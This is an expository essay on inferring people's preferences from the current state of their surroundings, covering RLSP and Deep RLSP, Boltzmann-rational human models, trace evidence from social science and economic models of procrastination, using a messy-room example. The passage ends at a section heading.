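# Human suboptimality, habit and neglect when preferences are inferred from the physical world

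## Reading preferences from the state of the physical world

A household robot can learn something about what people want by looking at their home. The owners have spent years moving things around, cleaning some of them and taking care not to break others, so the current state of the rooms is partly their doing. Machine-learning researchers have developed a method that starts from the current state of the world and works back to the preferences that would have produced it. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents one version of this method and describes a simple case in which it struggles. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, it is hard to infer from the mess alone how clean he would ideally like the room to be.

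### Four explanations of a shirt on the floor

A shirt on the floor of that room could be there for several reasons. Its position reflects a preference if Bob is content with it there, because he doesn't mind or because he likes to have it within reach. But he may want it in the wardrobe and get home after midnight from a second job. This is a constraint: a lack of time, money, permission or ability that stops a person from acting on a preference. Or he may have a free evening and want the shirt put away, but leave it because he keeps putting it off or no longer notices it. This is a human failing, a category that includes procrastination and inertia, which means staying with an existing arrangement when switching would be worth the direct effort and expense. Finally, a natural process may have put the shirt there, such as a draught that blew it off a chair while Bob was out.

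A helpful robot should leave the shirt alone if Bob prefers it on the floor, and put it away if he only lacks the time. If he keeps forgetting, the robot should probably put it away too, though Bob might reasonably want a say. If the wind blew it there, the shirt's position carries no information about his wishes. Lindner and colleagues ask the robot to separate what the user "couldn't control" from what the user "deliberately designed". Bob's mess fits neither description, because he could in some sense have cleaned it up and he did not design it.

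"Too busy" usually means that a person had other uses for the time and ranked them higher, so the mess shows that Bob valued a clean room less than whatever he did instead. It doesn't show whether he would want a clean room if it took him no time or effort, which is the question that matters for a cleaning robot. Other people may also have affected the room. A flatmate may have dropped the shirt or filled the wardrobe. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the state of the environment as one person's work, although in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain each other.

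Natural processes can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, gives the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but which is there in spite of what they do. A robot that looks for signs of human effort would never infer that preference.

### States, rewards and a model of Bob

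The formal version of this reasoning needs a few terms, which the shirt can illustrate. A state is a description of the world at one moment. The smallest useful version of Bob's room has two states, shirt on the floor and shirt in the wardrobe. An action is something Bob can do in a state, here picking the shirt up or leaving it. The dynamics give the chance of each next state after he acts. A shirt that Bob leaves on the floor stays there, and a shirt that he picks up ends in the wardrobe. If the window is open, the dynamics also include some chance that a shirt on a chair falls off. Shah and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a person produced some feature of the room without knowing the dynamics.

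A reward function gives each state a number for how much the person values it, say 1 for the shirt in the wardrobe and 0 for the shirt on the floor. A real room has too many states to list, so Shah and colleagues compute the number from a few weighted features, such as how many vases are broken, and the robot has to learn the weights.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for doing this in 2000: it might help to model how people and animals learn, and it could supply the reward function for a machine that has to behave well in a particular domain. IRL normally uses a record of what the person did. With state evidence, the robot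 has less information. It sees the shirt but none of the evenings when Bob walked past it, so it has to consider what Bob could have done that would leave the room looking this way. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm for this purpose called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

A robot can't infer a reward function from either kind of evidence without a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person with a given reward function chooses actions. Suppose the robot knows for certain that Bob left the shirt where it was. If Bob always does what best satisfies his preferences, he wants the shirt there. But he might want it gone if he is someone who never gets round to things.

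### The Boltzmann formula

Many researchers use a rule called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe it as widespread in psychology, economics and AI. For single actions it reads:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if Bob takes that action in that state. The sum runs over every action a′ available to him, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably he picks the better action.

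Suppose picking the shirt up has a Q of 3 and leaving it has a Q of 2. With β at 0.5, the exponentials are exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so Bob picks the shirt up with probability 4.48/7.20, or 62%. With β at 5, they are exp(15) and exp(10), and the probability is 99.3%. The probability depends only on β times the gap between the two Q values. At β = 0, Bob is equally likely to take either action, and as β grows without limit, his probability of taking the better one approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range among the model's practical attractions.

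The model does allow for mistakes. At β = 0.5, Bob leaves the shirt on the floor on 38% of evenings even though he would rather have it put away. The problem is that the model treats each evening's choice as independent, so Bob's failure on Monday doesn't affect what he does on Tuesday. Suppose the robot knows that the shirt fell ten evenings ago and has not moved. If Bob wants it put away, the probability that he leaves it ten times in a row is about 1 in 17,000. If he has the opposite preference, so that leaving the shirt has the higher Q by the same margin, the probability is nearly 1 in 100, which is about 148 times as high. A robot that started with even odds would end at odds of 148 to 1 that Bob prefers his shirt on the floor.

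Raising β makes this worse. At β = 5 the odds are exp(50) to 1, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. The more rational a designer assumes Bob to be, the more firmly the robot draws the wrong conclusion from a chore he never does. Lowering β weakens the conclusion but cannot reverse it, because no positive β describes a man who wants the shirt put away and reliably fails to do it.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make the same diagnosis using the example of a walk to work. A person can take route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A for four days. The Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats earlier actions as irrelevant to the next one given the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that real people repeat themselves, whether because of consistent biases, muscle memory or limited ability to compute.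 In some of the environments they studied, the Boltzmann model predicted human behaviour no better than a random baseline. Their example assumes that the reward function is known, so the error appears as a bad prediction. If the reward function is instead being inferred from the person's behaviour, the same error leads to the mistaken inference that the person prefers route A.

*Limited or Biased* (2022), which models investors in financial markets, also distinguishes people with limited abilities, who make random errors, from biased people, who systematically deviate from the best choice. Boltzmann rationality describes people with limited abilities.

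There are still good reasons to use the model. Jeon and colleagues derive it from the assumption that a person settles for a result that is, on average, within some tolerance of the best one, with a larger tolerance giving a lower β. It also needs little data and carries over to new settings, provided that people are close to optimal. But Jeon and colleagues warn that if the human model is wrong, a robot that adapts to its user may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The field still relies on the assumption that people are close to optimal. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe IRL as making this assumption, and call it "a big limitation" when the person is still learning how to act well.

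### Why researchers want this evidence anyway

Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons take somebody's time, but the state of a room is already there when the robot arrives, which is one reason to infer preferences from it. Lindner and colleagues call this state "effectively free". Jeon and colleagues mention shoes in a neat row at the entrance, which somebody must have made an effort to arrange, and a pristine carpet beside a paved path, which people must have walked around on purpose.

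The state of the world also shows what people want left alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot waiter whose reward function gives it a point for each dish served. To serve dishes faster, it might track dirt and oil over the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. The designer forgot to forbid this, which is understandable because people have a great many such preferences and are so used to having them satisfied that they don't think of them. Researchers in an older branch of AI met a similar difficulty, the frame problem, when they found that a description of an action has to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

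A designer could try to get round this by penalising every change the robot makes. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that such a robot, when asked for coffee, might go out and buy a cup to avoid disturbing the water and the coffee maker. Inference from the state is more selective because it gives more weight to things that took effort. If Alice did not care about her vase, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she had wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The vase is intact, so she presumably cares about it. The dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of her preferences, since dust settles whatever she wants.

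That principle is sensible for vases but doesn't help with Bob. Keeping a room clean takes effort, so a clean room is good evidence that someone wants it clean. A room gets messy when nobody makes that effort, and any of the four explanations could be the reason. Shah and Krasheninnikov likewise say that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward function will give the robot no incentive to clean.

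Robotics researchers now use arrangements of objects as evidence about particular households. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that learn how people organise their belongings from past arrangements and the current scene. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because the right place for an object depends on the user, and "the rules or habits of a household are not written down". The phrase groups rules with habits, which is harmless if the robot only has to put things back where they usually go. But a robot that has to find out what people want needs to distinguish them, since a habit can preserve an arrangement that nobody would choose again.

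### Wear and deposit

Social scientists used this kind of evidence half a century before roboticists did. In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), Eugene Webb and colleagues argued that interviews and questionnaires change what they measure, because people adjust their answers to what they think the researcher expects. Physical traces were a way to avoid this problem. Wylie and Chapman (2015), in *Material evidence*, summarise the claim that traces can reveal patterns of action, preference and intention that people are unaware of or would rather not disclose. They also cite the Tucson Garbage Project, which William Rathje started in the early 1970s. The project sorted household rubbish and often found that consumption differed starkly from what people reported in surveys.

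Webb and colleagues divided traces into two classes. Erosion is the selective wearing away of material, and accretion is the material people leave behind. Peine's workshop proceedings, *Unobtrusive Techniques to Study Social Behavior in Parks* (1984), include examples of each. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks about every six weeks, while tiles in other areas lasted for years. A researcher who wipes the glass front of an exhibit each night can count the nose prints on it the next day and estimate the visitors' ages from the height of the smudges. In Bob's room, the shirt is an example of accretion, and a thin patch in the carpet between the bed and desk would be an example of erosion.

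Neither class of trace shows why a person acted. Worn tiles may mean that an exhibit is popular, or that the tiles lie on the only route to the exit. *Observing Physical Traces* (2021) avoids the word "accretion" because the word covers anything left behind, whatever the person intended. Dishtowels that people hang on cabinet knobs beside a sink and cigarette ends in an ashtray after a party are both deposits.

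Some activities leave more traces than others, which *Observing Physical Traces* calls selective deposit. A researcher can estimate how much beer teenagers drank behind a school by counting the cans the next morning, but a game of poker may leave nothing. Some traces also last longer than others, as when a garden's paving stones remain visible for years after the flowers have gone. At home, selective deposit works against tidy people, because a month of putting shirts away leaves no object to count, while one evening's lapse leaves a shirt. Wear can also be an imprecise measure of use. In a study described in the Peine proceedings, heavily used trails were wider than lightly used ones but looked the same as moderately used ones.

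Earlier traces can also encourage later ones. People cross a lawn more freely once others have worn a path, and they litter more where there is already litter. *Observing Physical Traces* warns investigators against treating each act as independent of earlier ones, as the Boltzmann model does with Bob's evenings. The evidence is also not always as natural as Webb and colleagues hoped. A householder who knows that a researcher is coming may put the toys away first, and might well do the same on the day a robot arrives.

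Archaeologists have argued for decades over how much such evidence can show. Wylie and Chapman quote M. A. Smith, who held in 1955 that surviving remains have no necessary link to the human activities that produced them, and that inferring the activities from the remains was "a hopeless task". More optimistic colleagues replied that the limits lie in archaeologists' methods and background knowledge. That dispute is about inferring what somebody did from an object. A robot in Bob's room must also infer what Bob wants from what he did or failed to do.

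## How a reward is inferred from a single observed state

RLSP makes both inferences in one calculation. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm computes how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the world in the state the robot finds. It then chooses the reward function that makes this state most likely. Shah and colleagues call the problem IRL from a single state. In their setup, a person called Alice acts in a room for T time steps before the robot arrives.

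In a simplified example, Alice has a basket beside an apple tree. The basket was empty three time steps ago and now holds two apples. At each step she could either pick an apple or rest, and picking is worth w more to her than resting. The robot has to infer w without having seen her pick anything.

### From weights to a likelihood

As before, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

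Here, f(s) lists the features of state s, and θ lists their weights. Shah and colleagues chose the features by hand, so the robot can only learn preferences about things its designers thought to include. The weights stay the same for all T steps, so Alice's preferences never change during that time.

The human model turns the weights into behaviour. It is a version of the Boltzmann rule that takes account of later steps:

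π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

The first line gives the probability that Alice takes action a in state s at time t. Subtracting V inside the exponential has the same effect as dividing by the sum in the ordinary Boltzmann formula. P(s′ | s, a) is the dynamics, which the robot must already know. The formula no longer includes the rationality parameter β because doubling every weight changes Alice's behaviour exactly as doubling β would. A large inferred weight can therefore mean that Alice cares a great deal or that she is very consistent.

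The third line defines the value of an action by what follows it, so the calculation runs backwards from the last step. The finite-horizon assumption is that nothing after that step has any value. This treats Alice's plans as ending when the robot arrives, so a hallway full of moving boxes would look like something she wanted for its own sake.

With these pieces, the likelihood of the observed state s₀ is a sum over every past that ends in it:

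p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₜ) Π P(s′ | s, a) π_t(a | s)

The sum runs over all sequences of states and actions that end at s₀, and the product runs over the steps within each sequence. The term p(s₋ₜ) is the probability of the state T steps ago. Every action comes from the same policy π, so in this model one person causes every change that the dynamics don't.

In the apple example, three pasts fit the evidence, because Alice must have rested exactly once, at the first, second or third step. If she picks with probability q at each step, each of these pasts has probability q²(1 − q), and their total is 3q²(1 − q), which is largest when q is 2/3. Under the Boltzmann rule, an option that someone takes twice as often as the alternative is worth ln 2 more, so the robot concludes that w is about 0.69.

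### Following the gradient

With many features, the robot cannot find the best weights so directly. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction that raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. Shah and colleagues show that this direction, the gradient, has a simple form:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(past | θ)

Each term on the right contains the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if somebody had recorded that particular past. The robot has no recording, so it averages over all possible pasts, weighting each by its probability given the observed state and the current guess at θ.

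The main part of the gradient for a single past is the total of each feature along that past minus the average total that a person with the current weights would produce from the same starting point. If the past contains more of a feature than this average, the feature's weight goes up. A further term corrects for luck, so that Alice gets no credit for an outcome that chance produced after she acted.

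An Alice with w = 0 would pick half the time and collect 1.5 apples in three steps on average. In every past that fits the evidence, she collected two apples, so the gradient is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and w rises. It stops rising at ln 2, where the predicted average is also two apples.

Even a small room has far too many possible pasts to list, so RLSP uses dynamic programming, which carries running totals from each time step to the next instead of following each past separately. It must still enumerate every possible state. Shah and colleagues also gave the weights a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which keeps each weight near zero unless the observed state gives evidence otherwise. They tried a variant that samples many values of θ and so could show which weights remain uncertain, but it was slower and noisier, and they did not develop it further.

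### Tests in small rooms

The inferred reward is hard to test alone. It will probably rate the state Alice left as the best one possible, and a robot that starts there can earn the maximum by standing still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a specified reward that left something out, such as one that paid only for standing at a purple door, and added it to the inferred reward:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

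The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. Each robot's score is the true reward it earned as a fraction of what the best possible behaviour would earn.

The rooms were gridworlds, floors divided into squares with a few objects on them. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three baselines. The first follows the specified reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any departure from the features of the initial state. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In the results below, the robot knows Alice's starting state.

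| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
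| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first test, the shortest way to the purple door goes through a vase. Alice could have walked through it but did not, so RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight. The second test adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location because it doesn't help explain what Alice did. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

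In the apple and battery tests, the robot has to act. The specified reward in the apple test is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer the task from the two apples in a basket that used to be empty. Only the RLSP robot harvests any apples. In the battery tests, the train stops after ten time steps without a new battery, and one of the two spare batteries present when Alice started is gone. The specified reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version but covers only the purple door in the hard version. Both side-effect penalties treat using up a battery as an effect to avoid. RLSP infers that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivers the remaining battery.

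Some of the inferred weights were wrong even where the robot succeeded. RLSP also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, because a person who wants to get rid of batteries and a person who wants a running train would leave the room in almost the same state. It gave carpets a small positive weight because Alice's likely routes usually crossed them. These errors did no harm in the rooms where they arose, but a robot acting on the inferred dislike of batteries might do something unhelpful with a drawer full of them.

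In the test that RLSP failed, the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its inferred reward weight stayed near zero and the robot walked through it. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a robot that did not know where Alice had started and treated every starting state as equally likely. This robot avoided the vase. In some of the pasts it considered, Alice started at the purple door and her shortest path to the goal would have broken the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it.

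The repair depends on the robot not knowing where Alice started. If she did start in the far corner, the intact vase was not evidence of her preferences, and the robot reached the right behaviour by considering opportunities she never had. Lindner and colleagues reused the same rooms in 2021 and describe the near-zero weight as correct, because a vase that nobody passes shows very little about its owner. Uncertainty about the start also weakened other inferences. Broken vases in the first room received a smaller negative weight, and apples in the basket a smaller positive one, since some of them might have been there before Alice began.

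### Assuming the wrong amount of time

The robot also needs to know T, how long Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues tested the robot with wrong values of T, keeping the uniform prior over starting states. Performance fell when T was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so the robot stays unsure what she wanted.

When T was too long, the robot still learned what not to do. The evidence for this became stronger, because a vase that has survived a hundred steps is a better sign of care than one that has survived ten. But the robot did worse at learning what to do. If Alice had a hundred steps to pick apples and collected only two, she cannot have cared about them much. In the battery room with T at 100, the only past that fits the evidence has Alice waiting until the 98th step to put the battery in the train. Hardly any reward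 function explains such a delay, so performance fell there too.

In the simplified basket example, assuming that Alice acted for longer can reverse the inferred preference. Two apples after three steps suggested that she liked picking. Over a hundred steps, an Alice who was indifferent between picking and resting would collect about 50 apples. The likelihood of finding only two is highest when she picks 2% of the time, which puts w at about −3.9 and suggests that she strongly dislikes picking.

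Shah and colleagues treated this as a designer's mistake about T, but the same arithmetic applies when T is correct and the person spent most of the time on something else. Alice may have been in the room for all hundred steps and put off the apples for ninety of them. Any time she could have acted but did not counts against the preference, whatever kept her from acting. The human model also cannot describe Alice well if she really did leave the battery until the 98th step. Shah and colleagues stress that a wrong T did no harm compared with ignoring the state, because performance fell back towards what the specified reward would have achieved alone. That result comes from gridworlds, and they acknowledge that people make long plans in the real world and that a robot which sees only part of a plan might infer a bad reward.

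Jeon and colleagues propose a different formula for the same evidence. They treat the observed state as if Alice had chosen it from all the states she could have left, with a probability that rises exponentially with the average reward of the pasts leading to it. RLSP adds up the probabilities of those pasts, so having more pasts lead to a state makes it more probable. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the number of pasts makes no difference. With β at 1, two apples after a hundred steps would put w at about −0.4 instead of −3.9, because an indifferent Alice would be as likely to leave two apples as fifty. Their estimate is less extreme in this case, but their formula ignores how easily some states arise by chance. For example, a room can be untidy in far more ways than it can be tidy.

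### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP has to enumerate every possible state, so it doesn't work when states are continuous, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated animal's joints or a household robot's view of a real room. Lindner and colleagues addressed this with Deep RLSP, an algorithm that samples likely pasts instead of summing over all of them.

To sample a past, the algorithm starts from the observed state and runs the simulation backwards. One neural network, the inverse policy, guesses which action the person took to reach a state. Another, the inverse environment dynamics model, guesses which state the person was in before taking that action. The algorithm alternates between the two and can, in principle, go back as far as it likes. The gradient then takes three steps:

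1. Simulate backwards from the observed state, and add up the features along the way.
2. Start from the earliest state this reaches, simulate forwards with a policy trained on the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the forward total from the backward total, and move the weights in that direction.

The two simulations can disagree because only the backward one has to pass through the observed state. Suppose the robot sees an intact vase while its current guess is that the user wants the vase broken. The backward simulation contains an intact vase, but in the forward simulation the user breaks it. Subtracting the forward simulation from the backward one raises the reward for intact vases and lowers it for broken ones. When the two simulations match, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

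Deep RLSP also learns its features, which removes RLSP's dependence on a hand-written list. A network trained on random movements encodes each state as 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Lindner and colleagues kept feature learning separate from reward inference because a single state contains too little information for a network to learn both the features and their weights. A network that learned the whole reward at once might assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state.

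Deep RLSP still assumes, as RLSP does, that the person is a single Boltzmann-rational agent with fixed preferences, and it still needs a simulator for the forward dynamics. It also loses information about where the person started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a traveller leaving San Francisco airport, for whom the robot should infer a different flight depending on whether the journey began in New York or Tokyo. Without this information, the algorithm could in principle infer that nothing happened in the past and that the person does nothing, though they did not see this in their experiments. A room that nobody has tidied for a month would be a more demanding test, because its past does contain little action.

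Lindner and colleagues also kept the backward simulation short, starting with one step and gradually extending it to ten. At 30 steps the results were worse, probably because small errors in the backward model build up.

### What Deep RLSP recovered

Deep RLSP reproduced RLSP's behaviour in the gridworlds using the original hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues then moved to MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers often train jointed bodies to walk or balance. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward, took one or more states from its runs, and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one.

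They compared Deep RLSP with two other methods. AverageFeatures treats the observed state as good and rewards the robot for staying similar to it, with no attempt to work out how the state came about. GAIL, an imitation-learning method, trains a policy to behave like its examples and also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. These are the average returns over three runs when each method had one example to learn from:

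| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, where a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, where a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

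Deep RLSP learned something useful from one state in most of these tasks, though it fell well short of the policy that produced the state. Its results also varied widely, and the standard error for the pendulum, 299, was almost as large as the average. Surprisingly, AverageFeatures beat Deep RLSP on every task except the pendulum, and on the backwards cheetah it reached 93% of the trained policy's return. With ten states, Deep RLSP moved ahead on the forwards cheetah, by 6,917 to 6,245, but stayed behind on the backwards one, by 7,917 to 12,829.

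A MuJoCo state includes the speed of each joint as well as its position, as Lindner and colleagues point out in a later summary. This partly explains the baseline's success. A single state of a cheetah running backwards shows its direction and speed, so a robot that copies that state will run backwards. The shirt on Bob's floor isn't moving, and AverageFeatures would infer that it belongs there.

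The AverageFeatures baseline did worse where the history mattered. In the battery gridworld, it inferred that nobody should use up the last battery, since the observed state contained one. Lindner and colleagues also tested two skills that another algorithm had discovered and that are hard to describe with a reward function. In one, the cheetah moves slowly forward while balancing on its front leg, and in the other it leaps. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of the balancing skill from a single state, and needed 50 states to match the leaping fairly closely. AverageFeatures produced nothing resembling either skill. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their numerical comparison was inconclusive.

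The skill tests used the policies that Deep RLSP had learned while inferring the reward. Training a policy more thoroughly on the inferred reward made the leaping erratic, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward was good enough to guide a little training, but it had errors that more training exposed.

The MuJoCo experiments include no human failings. The "person" was a policy already trained to do its task well, and its training method, soft actor-critic, optimizes the same objective that Deep RLSP assumes people pursue. The human model was therefore about as accurate as it could be. In the gridworlds, Shah and colleagues wrote the true reward and the observed state themselves, and no room contained a chore that Alice wanted done but had neglected. Both sets of experiments show that a single state can reveal the preferences of someone who acts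 on them well, but they don't show what the algorithms would infer about Bob.

### Household arrangements since 2025

More recent work uses arrangements that people made, although it addresses an easier question. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements from 72 online workers, who put household objects away in virtual pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Ramachandruni and Chernova then removed some of the objects and tested how often different models put them back where the worker had placed them.

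One model, ConSOR, uses only the objects already in place, so it comes closest to inference from a single state. It chose the right spot 37% of the time in familiar environments and 31% in a new type of environment. ContextSortLM, which also uses five earlier arrangements by the same person, reached 59%. The extra evidence probably explains part of this gap, but ContextSortLM also uses a large language model and ConSOR does not. When the shelves were already fairly full, which gives much more evidence than a half-empty shelf, ConSOR did about as well as a language-model method that uses one earlier arrangement and ignores the current one.

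ContextSortLM was sensitive to stray objects, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. Ramachandruni and Chernova call such placements noise and hope to teach the model to ignore them. That would work for a mug left in the fridge once, but not for a pile of post that has sat on the kitchen table for six months. The pile is a stable feature of the scene, so a model trained to reproduce arrangements would learn to add to it.

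A model can also predict where an object will be without explaining why it is there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier models and proposes four reasons that a robot could weigh separately: whether an item fits the space, whether it is easy to reach in someone's routine, whether it belongs with related items, and whether other people would expect to find it there. In the study, 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated how much each reason had guided them. Their answers supported treating the reasons as distinct. But they had been asked to create an arrangement they liked, so neglect could not explain where the objects were.

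### How people read the same evidence

People make inferences of this kind all the time, and psychologists have modelled them with nearly the same mathematics. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people pictures of a small room with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door an unseen person had used and which goal that person was heading for. Their model sums over every path that could have left the crumbs, weighting each by how likely someone with that goal would be to take it, much as RLSP sums over possible pasts. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' average judgments, compared with 0.49 for a statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal.

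In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgments from the first experiment, which suggests that people reach their conclusions by reconstructing events. A third group judged whether one or two people had left two piles of crumbs, and the model fit these judgments less closely, at 0.76.

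These correlations measure agreement between people and a model, not accuracy, since nobody had walked through the rooms. The model assumes that the unseen person moved efficiently, and the researchers told participants that this person went directly to one goal. Participants still drew inefficient paths more often than the model did. *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy by asking people to work out from sights and sounds what somebody had done in a house, such as getting a snack or watching television. People were fairly accurate. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, came close to their overall score, but its answers on individual cases had little in common with theirs.

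Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger, in *The Signature of All Things*, found that children aged four to six could infer what somebody knew from a still image. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), who review this research, give the example of a dresser with some drawers open. A child can judge from the drawers whether somebody was searching or just playing, and how sure that person was of where to look.

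People also seem to expect human failings in a way that RLSP does not model. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people searching among block towers find one with small, humanlike errors faster than a perfectly aligned one, and that they tend to think a flawless object came from a factory. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil and a half-finished crossword. A visitor might guess that the receptionist was procrastinating or had little to do, and neither guess implies that the crossword was the receptionist's main goal that day.

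Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people who see a messy room often conclude that its owner is disorganised, apparently without reconstructing how each object got there. That conclusion describes how the owner acts, but leaves open whether they would like the room to be tidy. It may also be unfair if the owner works a second job and has little time to tidy.

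## Why things are left undone

Bob may leave the shirt on the floor because he puts off picking it up each evening, fully intending to do it tomorrow. He may also never find it worth getting up for, or he may have stopped noticing it. Calling him disorganised doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Economists have models of each, and field evidence from printers, thermostats, insurance plans and draughty houses. They disagree about how much apparent neglect is neglect, because some of it could be a sensible response to drawbacks that an outsider can't see.

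### The tap that Bob will fix tomorrow

Suppose a tap in Bob's kitchen drips. Fixing it would have a downside of 6 today, mostly effort, and would bring benefits worth 10 from tomorrow onwards. If he gave every day equal weight, he would gain 4 by fixing it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, use a model of present bias to explain why he might not. A person with present bias gives everything later than now an extra discount b, a number between 0 and 1. On day t, Bob values what lies ahead as

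U_t = u_t + b (δ u_{t+1} + δ² u_{t+2} + …)

Here, u_t is how well off Bob is on day t, and δ is an ordinary discount factor that reduces the value of each further day by the same proportion. If b is 1, his plans stay consistent over time. If b is below 1, his preference for the earlier of two dates grows as that date approaches, so he may abandon a plan on the day he meant to carry it out.

Suppose b = 0.5 and δ = 1, so there is no ordinary discounting. Doing the repair today is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to Bob, because the cost counts in full and the benefit counts half. Planning it for tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, because both the cost and the benefit are in the future and count half. Never doing it is worth 0, so Bob prefers to fix the tap tomorrow. The next day he faces the same choice, so if he believes each day that he will keep to the plan, he never fixes the tap.

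| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair today | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Plan the repair for tomorrow | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Never repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin call this Bob naive, because he has present bias today but expects to have none tomorrow. A sophisticated person correctly predicts his own future present bias. At b = 0.5, a sophisticated Bob also leaves the tap dripping. Unlike the naive Bob, he knows that he won't fix it tomorrow either, so he compares fixing it now, at −1, with never fixing it, at 0.

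Neither man is procrastinating by O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition, which covers only tasks that a person would rather do now than never. On any given day, Bob would rather never fix the tap than fix it that day. It is debatable whether he wants it fixed at all, since he does when he thinks about doing it tomorrow but not when he thinks about doing it today. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure how badly someone has done from a long-run view that leaves out b, and by that measure Bob loses the full 4.

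At b = 0.7, doing the repair today is worth 1, which is better than never doing it. The naive Bob still postpones it every day, because doing it tomorrow always looks better, at 2.8. The sophisticated Bob's choice depends on whether he loses anything by waiting. He usually does, because he has no working tap in the meantime. Suppose a working tap is worth 1 a day and δ is 10/11, which keeps the total benefit at 10. A repair today is still worth 1, while a repair in ten days is worth 1.08 and a repair in eleven days is worth 0.98. He will therefore accept a delay of ten days but not eleven. He also correctly predicts when he will act, and in the model he fixes the tap by the eleventh day at the latest.

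Most people are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose Bob knows that he has present bias but thinks his b will be 0.75 in future, when it will really be 0.7. By the same calculation, he concludes that he will never tolerate more than seven days' delay, so he expects to do the repair within eight days even if he skips it today. He can tolerate eight days, so he skips it, and he reasons the same way every morning. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however slight a person's naivety, there is some task they will put off for ever. For a given task, though, someone close enough to sophisticated will get it done.

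### Why important jobs can wait longest

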